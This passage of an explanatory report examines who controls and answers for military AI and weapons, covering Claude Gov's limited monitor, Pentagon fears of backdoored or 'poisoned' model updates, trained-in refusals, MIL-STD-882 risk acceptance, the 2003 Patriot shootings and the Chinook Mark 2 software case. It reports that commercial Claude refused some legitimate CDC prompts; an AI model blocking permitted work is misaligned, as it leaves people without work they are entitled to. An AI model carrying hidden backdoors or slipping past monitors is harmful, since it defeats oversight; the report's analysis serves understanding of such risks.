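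The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot stop anything, and Anthropic does not see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. If a Pentagon office had violated the policy, the company would have learned of it only from a partner, a journalist or someone inside.

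These facts come mostly from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. He has an interest in showing that the company could not interfere with military operations. But the government had just as strong an interest in proving him wrong and submitted no evidence that did so. In its own arguments, it relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing. The court did not inspect the systems, and its account covers only Anthropic's arrangements. Another developer could agree to terms that give it remote access.

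The arrangement should reassure a commander who worries about losing a tool during an operation, but it is less reassuring for the developer's engineers. If they discovered the ambulance fault after deployment, they could warn the prime contractor and start training a replacement, which the Pentagon would then have to test. In the meantime, only the customer could take the faulty copy out of use.

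It is also hard to get information from the Pentagon back to the developer. The analysts who use the model see its mistakes and the Pentagon holds the records, but the people best able to explain those mistakes may work for a company that sees neither. Much of the material will be classified. A contract could still require the Pentagon to report serious errors to the developer and give a few of the developer's engineers with security clearances access to examples. Without such an arrangement, a fault could go unrecognised for months because each side had only part of the information needed to identify it.

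### What the developer decides before delivery

The developer has the most technical influence while training the model. Training can make a model refuse certain requests, and these refusals work even on a classified network with no connection to the company because they are part of the model. Claude Gov has some of the same trained-in protections as the commercial version.

Refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness, or was unhappy with the solution.

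Training a model to refuse requests is a crude way to control how a military customer uses it. The model receives a prompt, perhaps with some documents, and rarely has information about the whole operation. A request to plan a drone's route could be for a strike or for finding a lost patrol. A developer that trains the model to refuse everything resembling a strike will block some rescues, but if it trains the model to refuse very little, it will have to rely on the contract. The customer can at least discover ordinary refusals in testing, then ask for a different model or buy from someone else.

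The Pentagon worried more about behaviour it might not discover. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Claude would be "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are secret ways for an outsider to get in or take control. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, one deliberately made to misbehave.

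Judge Lin found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would hide something in an update, and noted that many other technology suppliers could try to do so. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. That concession badly weakens the case against Anthropic in particular, but all such models still pose a risk because nobody can test them exhaustively. A fault that appears only in rare conditions may go undetected, whether somebody put it there or it arose by accident in training.

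Owning the model would not remove this problem. Britain's ministry could hope to learn what it needed about the Chinook from source code, but a large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them will learn very little about how the model will behave in snow. The Pentagon could hold unlimited rights in those numbers and still not know why the model misclassified an ambulance as a truck. A description of the training data, the developer's own test results (including the bad ones) and permission to retrain the model would be more useful. The developer can provide all three, and the customer has the most leverage to get them before it buys.

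The developer can also decline to supply the next version. The old copy would keep working, since nobody outside can switch it off, but it would gradually fall behind newer models and changing conditions. Withholding updates therefore gives the developer some influence over a long relationship, but it wouldn't help an engineer prevent a mistake next week.

### Replaceable models

A customer that can easily change suppliers has less to fear from any of them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose building military systems so that the government can replace one commercial model with another. By "decision sovereignty" they mean the state's control over

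- which model outputs may inform which actions,
- which model handles each task,
- which version runs and when it changes,
- what the system refuses or sends to a more senior person,
- what records it keeps, and
- who approves the final action.

In Wei and Shu's design, a commercial model produces analysis in a standard format. Government-owned software chooses the model for each task, checks the result against the government's rules, sends difficult cases to human reviewers and records which model and version produced each answer. No model can set off a strike by itself. If a supplier withdraws, the government switches to another model or carries on with fewer functions. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

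They also describe five ways in which a supplier can gain influence over a military customer without meaning any harm. The supplier can build its own rules into the model, change the model's behaviour through updates, or gain bargaining power because it might withdraw. It may be the only one that can explain why the model refused a request. The customer may also gradually adapt its habits to the product. Claude Gov's static copy already protects the Pentagon from surprise updates and a sudden shutdown, but it offers much less protection against trained-in rules, unexplained refusals or habit. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it did not expect to replace them quickly.

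The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no trial of it. They are also promoting their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, and Shu works at an institute of the same name. They withhold its inner workings as trade secrets, even though the plan is meant to reduce dependence on suppliers. A government that bought the controlling software without access to its source code could repeat the Chinook mistake in the most important part of the system.

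A standard format lets a new model connect to the system, but the new model will make different mistakes from the old one. It might, for example, recognise ambulances in snow but confuse school buses with military trucks in dust. Testers would have to examine it afresh, and analysts would have to learn when to distrust it, as they had with the old model. The surest protection is to keep a second model tested and ready, which means testing two models whenever conditions change. If the Pentagon won't pay for that, it can formally replace a supplier but may have no safe substitute when it needs one.

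State control of the rules would also let officials remove a restriction that the developer added because the model was unreliable. Wei and Shu's human reviewers could object if they understood the model and did not work for someone under pressure to put it into service quickly.

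## Who may accept a known safety risk

Engineers rarely remove every hazard from a weapon. In the American armed forces, they describe the hazards that remain, and an official decides whether to accept them. This procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard that the Pentagon can write into its contracts. The current edition appears to be the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which a commercial catalogue listed as active in June 2026. DeLuca (2024) reports that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and describes possible editions F and G that may replace it.

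The standard requires the programme to keep a tracking system that records every hazard it identifies, the estimated risk, the steps taken to reduce it and any decision to accept the remaining risk. The government and the contractor can both read this record. If a company later needs the defence in *Boyle*, an entry is good evidence that it warned the government. But an entry does not stop the project, because the standard only requires the right official to accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

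### From hazard to signature

Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be. The worst category, catastrophic, covers any accident that could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. A hazard that could kill one person therefore gets the same rating as one that could kill 200. The next category, critical, includes accidents that could put at least three people in hospital, and the two lower categories cover lesser injuries and losses.

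They then estimate how likely the accident is. The standard describes five levels in words, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", and an appendix gives example figures for each. The two ratings together determine the risk level.

| Probability, with the example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
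| Probable: from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: from 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The remote band is a hundred times wider than each of the two above it. According to slides from a 2005 conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association, the committee that chose the figures had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time. It therefore skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a number that came from the munitions world and "seemed unapproachable". So accepting a one-in-2,000 chance of killing someone requires the same signature as accepting a one-in-900,000 chance.

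The level of a safety risk determines who may accept it. According to slides from a 2012 NDIA conference, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks, an official at the level of a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the service's acquisition chief accepts high ones. Portfolio executives have since replaced programme executive officers, and the titles may change again.

For serious and high risks, a user representative of equal rank must also agree in writing. This gives worried engineers a second person to persuade. When a system goes into service, however, the representative speaks for its users, who may not be the people it endangers. For an Army missile battery, an Army command would speak for the crews, but the pilots at risk might belong to the Navy or to another country. The rule for tests is better in this respect because the representative comes from the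 command responsible for the people exposed.

The standard also ranks ways to reduce a risk. The best is to design the hazard out, and the weakest are signs, procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on the weakest alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. But the duty to reduce risk applies only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", which are the programme manager's responsibility.

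The official who signs to accept a risk is answerable for weighing the hazard against the military need. But that official usually sees only a risk level and a summary, so the decision depends heavily on the engineers who estimated the probability of an accident, and on whether their manager wanted a lower number.

### One in 500 or one in 2,000

Suppose a missile battery uses software to tell aircraft from incoming missiles, and the software sometimes labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. For simplicity, assume the battery fires at everything labeled a missile and always hits. Any such error could kill the aircraft's crew, so the severity is catastrophic.

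The engineers run 1,000 trials, each simulating one friendly aircraft flying past, and the software makes two errors. They estimate an error rate of 1 in 500, which is classed as "occasional," so the risk is "high" and the service's acquisition chief must sign to accept it. They then adjust the software and run 2,000 new trials, in which it makes one error. The estimated rate is now 1 in 2,000, which is classed as "remote," so the risk falls to "serious" and a portfolio executive can accept it.

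One error in 2,000 trials is weak evidence for that change, because a system with a worse error rate could easily have produced the same result by luck. The usual way to allow for luck is to calculate a 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing so few errors. Here the bound is about 1 in 420, which is still in the occasional band. The standard calls for "appropriate and representative" data but does not set a confidence level, so using the bound instead of the estimate can change who may accept the risk.

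If n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is approximately 3/n. This comes from setting the chance of n clean trials in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for the error rate p. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The engineers need about 3,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million, the point at which the programme manager could accept the risk alone.

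Even software with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. A programme could run more trials and allow a few errors, but that costs more. Few programmes can fly thousands of aircraft past a battery, so most will rely mainly on simulations, and the results will depend on how realistic the simulated conditions are.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose that every aircraft in the trials has a working transponder, the radio that identifies it as friendly, but that 1% of aircraft in the war have broken ones and the software mislabels a fifth of those. The overall error rate is 1% of 20%, or 1 in 500, even if the software labels every other aircraft correctly. The 3,000 clean trials could not have revealed this, and neither could 3,000 more of the same kind, because none would include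 a broken transponder. The trials may also not be independent, since replaying ten recorded flights 300 times each mostly tests ten flights.

The 2012 NDIA slides address part of this problem by limiting each risk acceptance to a particular version of the system and particular conditions of use. If either changes, an official should sign again. That depends on someone noticing the change, which is harder in a war because the people who would notice are busy.

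Programmes can also choose whether to express probability per flight, per missile fired or over the life of a launcher, as long as they document the choice. If a battery has a 1 in 2,000 chance of shooting down each friendly aircraft that passes, and 1,000 pass during a deployment, it has about a 39% chance of shooting down at least one. The same software therefore poses a serious risk if the programme counts per aircraft, but a high risk if it counts per deployment, because the probability is then classed as frequent.

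### How the standard treats software

The standard itself warns that the probability of a single software function failing is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out, but software gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same problematic input, so its failure rate depends on how often its surroundings produce that input.

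Programmes therefore assess software by how much control it has and how bad a failure would be. Together these determine the level of rigour, which is how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software. The table shows what the standard requires when a failure could kill someone.

| Control category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone or anything else to intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing |
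| Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, but without analysing the code |
| Influential | Gives operators safety information, but they need not act on it to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety testing |
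| No safety impact | Has no role in safety | None |

A programme that skips any of the safety work must treat the software as a risk. If the skipped task is one set for autonomous software that could kill, the risk is high, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition chief to accept the risk. This gives a manager in a hurry a reason to test, because it is embarrassing to ask a very senior official to sign for untested software.

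The weak point is the choice of category. The drone-video model with the ambulance problem only draws boxes on a screen, and an analyst checks them. A programme could call the analyst an independent safeguard, put the model in the third category and avoid the code analysis. But an analyst who has 20 seconds and only the same blurred video is not very independent. If the commander later shortens the time for checking, the model in effect moves up a category even though its software is unchanged.

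Analysing the code also reveals less about an AI model than about ordinary software. Newer Pentagon rules cover a different use of AI, in writing software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 8, 2026, a person has had to review and approve any change an AI tool makes to a safety-critical function. Programmes must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software.

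### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify the objects on its radar and show them to the crew as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review described in 2005. It also sends out coded signals that transponders on friendly aircraft should answer.

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* summarizes all three incidents.

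The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software used generic criteria, which the board thought should have been much tighter, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. The rules for firing in self-defence were not robust enough to catch the mistake. The Tornado did not reply to the identification signals, probably because its equipment was faulty. The battery was also operating on its own, with only some of its communications equipment.

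The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the crew as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

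The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the board was puzzled why nobody had mustered the support for a robust fix.

Misclassification was an even older problem. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since its early days, later wrote that operational tests in the 1980s had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews were not warned about it in training. According to a postwar Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had also lost skill at tracking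 aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

There were also warnings during the war. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, said the crew's screens showed American aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Sometimes the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. The Register quotes a witness recalling that a technical representative from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in and told everyone not to shoot. The representative seems to have known something the crew did not, but could only tell them not to fire.

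The public accounts do not name any official who signed for the risk of misclassification, so it is hard to know whether the Army knowingly accepted it or never made a decision. The 2003 figures show how difficult the risk would have been to rate. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, which matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements. At that rate, the probability is "frequent" and the risk is "high". But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the main phase of the war, and two losses in 41,000 is roughly 1 in 20,000, which makes the probability "remote" and the risk only "serious". This second figure is also rough, because many of those missions never went near a Patriot.

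The Defense Science Board noted that, with so many aircraft in the air, Patriots had millions of chances to detect a friendly one, and at that scale even a very unlikely error would probably kill someone. Peacetime tests with a few aircraft would not have shown this.

The board and Hawley agreed that the Patriot had too much freedom to act on its own, but they stressed different remedies. SpaceNews reported that the board wanted crews to play a larger part in choosing targets. The board also wanted better identification equipment and a way to combine data from different sensors. Hawley, who led a study of the shootings at the request of the Army's air defence commander, thought giving crews more control would achieve little without much better training. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then spotting its one mistake in a minute. In his view, an automated system with a poorly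 trained crew is fully automated in practice. Hawley's argument seems stronger, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power not to fire and did not know when to use it.

Switching the Patriots off would also have been dangerous. According to Fox News, they appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, any of which could have hit a crowded base. A well-informed official might reasonably have kept them running, but could also have tightened the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, told crews about the false alarms, and asked whether firing within a minute was justified when Iraq had so few of these missiles.

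### Submarines and the technical authority

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, divides the decision differently. It began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Before the last voyage, the shipyard had tested a sample of similar joints and found about 14% below standard, but left most of the others untested.

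SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that let it surface after flooding. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule, but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. If a part fails a requirement, the programme manager can waive the requirement only if the technical authority, whose engineers do not have the same deadline, agrees. A third group checks that the shipyard did the work and kept the records. Under MIL-STD-882, by contrast, a programme manager who runs out of time can ask a superior to accept a serious risk, and that superior may have the same deadline.

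The programme also requires a different kind of evidence. It must be a verifiable fact from an observation, measurement or test, such as a weld inspector's record of a particular joint. The programme generally doesn't accept a calculation that the joint has a one-in-2,000 chance of failing, because nobody can check it.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better materials, training and designs must explain some of the improvement, and the Navy cannot run the same fleet without SUBSAFE for comparison.

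The programme is narrow, and it depends on honest records. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified test results for steel castings used in submarines, and the Navy's checks did not catch it until 2017. SUBSAFE's idea of evidence would also be difficult to apply to an AI model. A joint changes little between inspection in the shipyard and use at sea, but a model that passes its tests may later be given pictures unlike any in its training or tests.

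The separation of powers would be easier to copy. A technical authority could bar anyone from using the drone-video model in snow until it passes winter tests, and the programme manager could not overrule it. The Pentagon's 2025 reform is moving away from this separation for the sake of speed. A technical authority with no deadline risks little by refusing approval, and its delays can leave troops with older and more dangerous equipment.

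### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons need further approvals from senior officials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets by themselves. The directive does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets the appropriate level vary with the weapon and the situation.

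Before formal development of such a weapon begins, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it goes into service, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the Pentagon's acquisition chief replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The weapon must also be tested in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to fool it. If its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it needs a new review. This process handles changed conditions better than a single sign-off, although someone still has to decide which changes are substantial.

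The directive has large exceptions. One covers supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons aim at objects such as missiles. A battery like the Patriot could qualify, so the senior officials might never review a weapon like the one that shot down the Tornado. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The AGORA law database's entry for the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists a provision on notifying Congress of these waivers.

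A decision-support tool like the drone-video model is probably outside the senior review, because a person picks each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would bring many more AI tools under review, but it would also add work for a few very busy officials, who might then look at each tool less closely.

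The directive may change soon, if it has not already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on July 24 and argued for tightening the definitions rather than starting again. The definitions matter because they determine whether a weapon needs three senior signatures or none.

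In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If the military makes this change, more operators will, like the Patriot crew, have to watch a machine and decide when to distrust it.

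### When a refusal needs a signature

A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, changes how officials weigh risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

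Under MIL-STD-882, the official who accepts a risk must sign for it. The memo now also requires a signature from an official who refuses one. This seems fair in one way, because a drone can kill a soldier while a weapon awaits approval, just as a faulty weapon can shoot down a pilot, and officials who delay approval have often faced no consequences. But the memo also makes cautious officials easy to identify. An official who expects a call from the secretary's office may approve a weapon that he or she would otherwise have sent back for more tests.

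The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time when conditions are the same, but a counter-drone gun that worked safely at a desert outpost may be much less safe at a base near a civilian airport, and someone has to recognize that difference as material. Officials can issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The amount of testing matters because 100 trials without an error cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 3%.

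The memo does not abolish safety reviews. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members.

### British rules for military AI

Britain gives more of this responsibility to the people who operate the equipment. In military aviation, a senior commander called a duty holder is personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft under his or her command. The duty holder must keep these risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them further unless the cost or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is stricter than MIL-STD-882's because a tight schedule alone would not normally justify leaving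 a risk unreduced.

The Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on making AI dependable. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it applies the ministry's ethical principles. Teams must assess the ethical risks of an AI project, and more serious risks need more senior approval. Teams must also consider reliability throughout the system's life, including its intended operating conditions, its data and how they will monitor it in use. Existing safety rules still apply.

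For the drone-video model, this would prompt someone to ask about snow before the first winter and to keep checking the model's mistakes afterwards. JSP 936 does not give the engineers who find the problem a veto. They can record it in the risk assessment and press the senior officer to act, but someone else decides whether to use the model. The power of a tester in an independent office depends on whether that office can refuse to certify the system or can only report its objections.

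## Testers who can object and testers who can refuse

A tester who finds that a system is dangerous may only have the power to tell the people running the project. The Pentagon's test office has somewhat more power, because it also reports to Congress and one important decision has to wait for its report. An authorizing official has still more, and can keep software off a military network by refusing to sign. The British Chinook Mark 2 helicopter shows how little advice can achieve by itself.

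### The Chinook Mark 2

In the early 1990s the RAF sent its Chinook transport helicopters back to Boeing for an upgrade to the Mark 2 standard. The upgrade replaced the engines' hydro-mechanical fuel control with a Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC), a computer that set the fuel flow to match the pilot's demand for power. Too much fuel could make an engine race out of control, and too little could stop it. The pilots had no mechanical control to fall back on, and even the backup mode ran on software, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* (2009). Boeing rated the software safety-critical.

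The Ministry of Defence had its own experts check the software at the Aircraft and Armament Experimental Establishment at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, a test centre that belonged to the ministry's procurement branch, not the RAF. Their normal method was static code analysis, in which specialists study the source code and its documents, partly with mathematical tools, without running the program. A contractor, EDS-Scicon, began the analysis but gave up after 17% of the code. By then it had listed 21 anomalies in the most serious category and 153 in the next, plus 35 and 39 respectively in the documents.

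In a letter of September 30, 1993, printed in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2*, Boscombe Down's superintendent of engineering systems wrote that one anomaly in the top category and three to five in the next would have been reasonable. An anomaly is not necessarily a fault that could stop an engine, but the software had so many that the superintendent called it "unintelligible". Nobody could verify it independently, and any correction would require verifying all of it again.

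The superintendent described one anomaly as "positively dangerous". The program relied on an undocumented feature of its Intel processor, and EDS-Scicon worried that a future change to the chip could make the FADEC malfunction. Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, gave an assurance that it worked correctly, but EDS-Scicon was not satisfied.

Test hours could not make up for this. All versions of the FADEC together had run for less than 100,000 hours, nearly all of them on development versions and under 100 on the version going into the helicopters. The superintendent called this more than five orders of magnitude too little, even for hardware. That implies a requirement of over ten million hours, or more than 1,000 years of continuous running. By the 3/n rule, 100 hours without a failure could not rule out a failure about every 33 hours. The superintendent also rejected putting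 any number on the risk, because software errors do not occur at random.

The test centre at Boscombe Down could only advise. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes how the centre reported to the Chinook project team, which prepared the safety case (the argument that the aircraft was safe enough to use). The Controller Aircraft, a senior official, then issued a release, and the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, an RAF officer, issued a second one that allowed squadrons to fly.

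The superintendent wrote that Boscombe Down could not recommend release and that the ministry should urgently consider rewriting the software. On October 12 the chief superintendent confirmed by letter that this was the centre's formal position. The chief superintendent acknowledged that the refusal "will cause you a problem", promised to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk during the flight trials, and allowed for the possibility that the ministry would release the aircraft anyway.

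The ministry did so within a month. The Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release on November 9, 1993, and the Assistant Chief, Sir Anthony Bagnall, issued his soon afterwards. Boscombe Down had suggested precautions to reduce what it called an "unquantifiable risk", and the release made them compulsory. Crews had to keep the helicopter below 18 tonnes, so that it could land on one engine, and to land as soon as possible if an engine switched itself to backup mode. But squadrons got the helicopter with the software that Boscombe Down wanted rewritten. The precautions also depended on crews following instructions, and the manuals they got were incomplete and in some places inaccurate.

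Engine problems soon appeared in service. On June 2, 1994, Boscombe Down's helicopter test squadron, a military unit, sent the Chinook project manager a memo about them. On the ground, engines had stopped when crews selected the backup mode, and one had accelerated out of control. Then an engine malfunctioned during an undemanding flight and overheated at least three times, and its power turbine had to be replaced. The squadron conceded that the actual risk was the same as when the trials began, but it now understood the risk much better and considered it unacceptable.

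Boscombe Down had stopped its trials flights the day before, according to Computer Weekly. The squadron now refused to authorise any more until it had a clear explanation of the faults and a remedy, and it would no longer accept "no fault found" as an answer. It said RAF crews were probably in more danger than its own, because they could not plan their flights around the helicopter's weaknesses. It had no power to ground the RAF's own Chinooks, but it wanted the RAF to receive a recommendation, "in the strongest possible terms", to stop flying them.

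The squadrons kept flying, and at 5:59 that afternoon Chinook ZD576 crashed into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in south-west Scotland. All 29 people aboard died, including 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community travelling to a conference. The helicopter had joined its detachment two days earlier and had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade. *RAF Justice*, Computer Weekly's long report on the case, says that one of the pilots, Jonathan Tapper, had asked the week before to keep an older Mark 1 in Northern Ireland for longer, but none was available.

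The squadron's memo could hardly have stopped that flight, because it was dated the same day and went to officials who would then have had to write to the RAF. The 1993 advice had been a much better opportunity to stop it.

Commanders had serious reasons to keep flying. In a passage quoted on the Chinook Justice Campaign's website, Philip and colleagues say commanders had to weigh the risk of an unfamiliar helicopter with a history of malfunctions against the risk to troops moving on the ground. The RAF had taken over most troop movements in Northern Ireland in 1988, after terrorists attacked an Army bus. A veto might also have lasted for years, since the ministry did not issue a full release until September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software. These reasons are weaker for a trip to a conference near Inverness, because the passengers could presumably have taken another type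 of aircraft.

Some in the RAF resented the testers. Campaign4Change, a campaigning blog, quotes a draft memo that a senior RAF officer wrote days after the crash. The officer complained that Boscombe Down's attitude "does nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft", but an accurate warning about an engine would have the same effect.

### What caused the crash

Nobody has shown that the software caused the crash. Accident investigators found signs that both engines were running normally. They found no malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. The helicopter approached the cloud-covered headland fast and low. The rules required a crew that lost sight of the ground to turn away from high terrain and climb hard. In 2010 two former air chief marshals, Michael Graydon and Michael Alcock, wrote that the FADEC was irrelevant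 and that the pilots had been grossly negligent, according to Computer Weekly's *Senior airmen question safety of Chinook software*.

Critics reply that very little evidence survived. The helicopter had no voice or data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The chief engineering investigator said he could not verify that the helicopter had been working properly before the impact. Judging by the controls, the pilots wanted full power, but the engines were delivering only a moderate amount.

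Investigators had also asked the FADEC's contractor, Textron Lycoming, to help judge whether its equipment was faulty. *RAF Justice* reports that the investigators did not know the ministry was suing the company over defects in the FADEC's design. The lawsuit is a good reason to distrust the contractor's opinion that the fault codes in the wreckage were insignificant, but it is not evidence that an engine failed. Computer Weekly, which uncovered much of this, was campaigning to clear the pilots.

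The public evidence better supports the sceptics on the cause of the crash. That doesn't settle whether the ministry should have released the helicopter, because an aircraft can be unfit to fly and still crash for some other reason.

The RAF's board of inquiry could not establish a definite cause. It thought the crew had most probably chosen too gentle a climb, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed its work found both dead pilots grossly negligent. RAF rules allowed that finding only when there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". In 2011 Philip and colleagues concluded that there was room for doubt, and the government set the finding aside and apologised to the pilots' families. They rejected the criticism that the board had paid too little attention to airworthiness. Liam Fox, then defence secretary, told MPs that the exact cause would never be known and that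 people alleging a cover-up of technical faults would "find no support here" (debate in Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011).

Fox has since changed his mind. In June 2026 he wrote to the prime minister that the information the ministry gave the review about airworthiness "was not correct", according to West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* (2026). Two of the review's four members also support a new investigation.

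The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents more than 55 relatives of the victims, tried to challenge the ministry's failure to hold one. On July 14, 2026, the High Court refused to let the claim proceed. Mr Justice Butcher found that the families had brought it too late, more than 14 years after the review, and had shown no "cogent grounds" for an exception (Scottish Legal News' *Chinook crash legal challenge against MoD thrown out*). The families' lawyers stressed that he had not ruled on the merits of their evidence (West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*) and said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights.

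The ministry is still searching its archive. It had recalled about 280 files by July, and in September the defence secretary was preparing to answer 20 of the campaign's 225 questions, according to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*.

### The Military Aviation Authority

Britain reformed military air safety after a different accident. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the loss for the government and reported in 2009. BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod had missed the danger, which it should have identified. Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's project team and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, which now runs Boscombe Down, for letting poor work through, so having an independent tester had not been enough.

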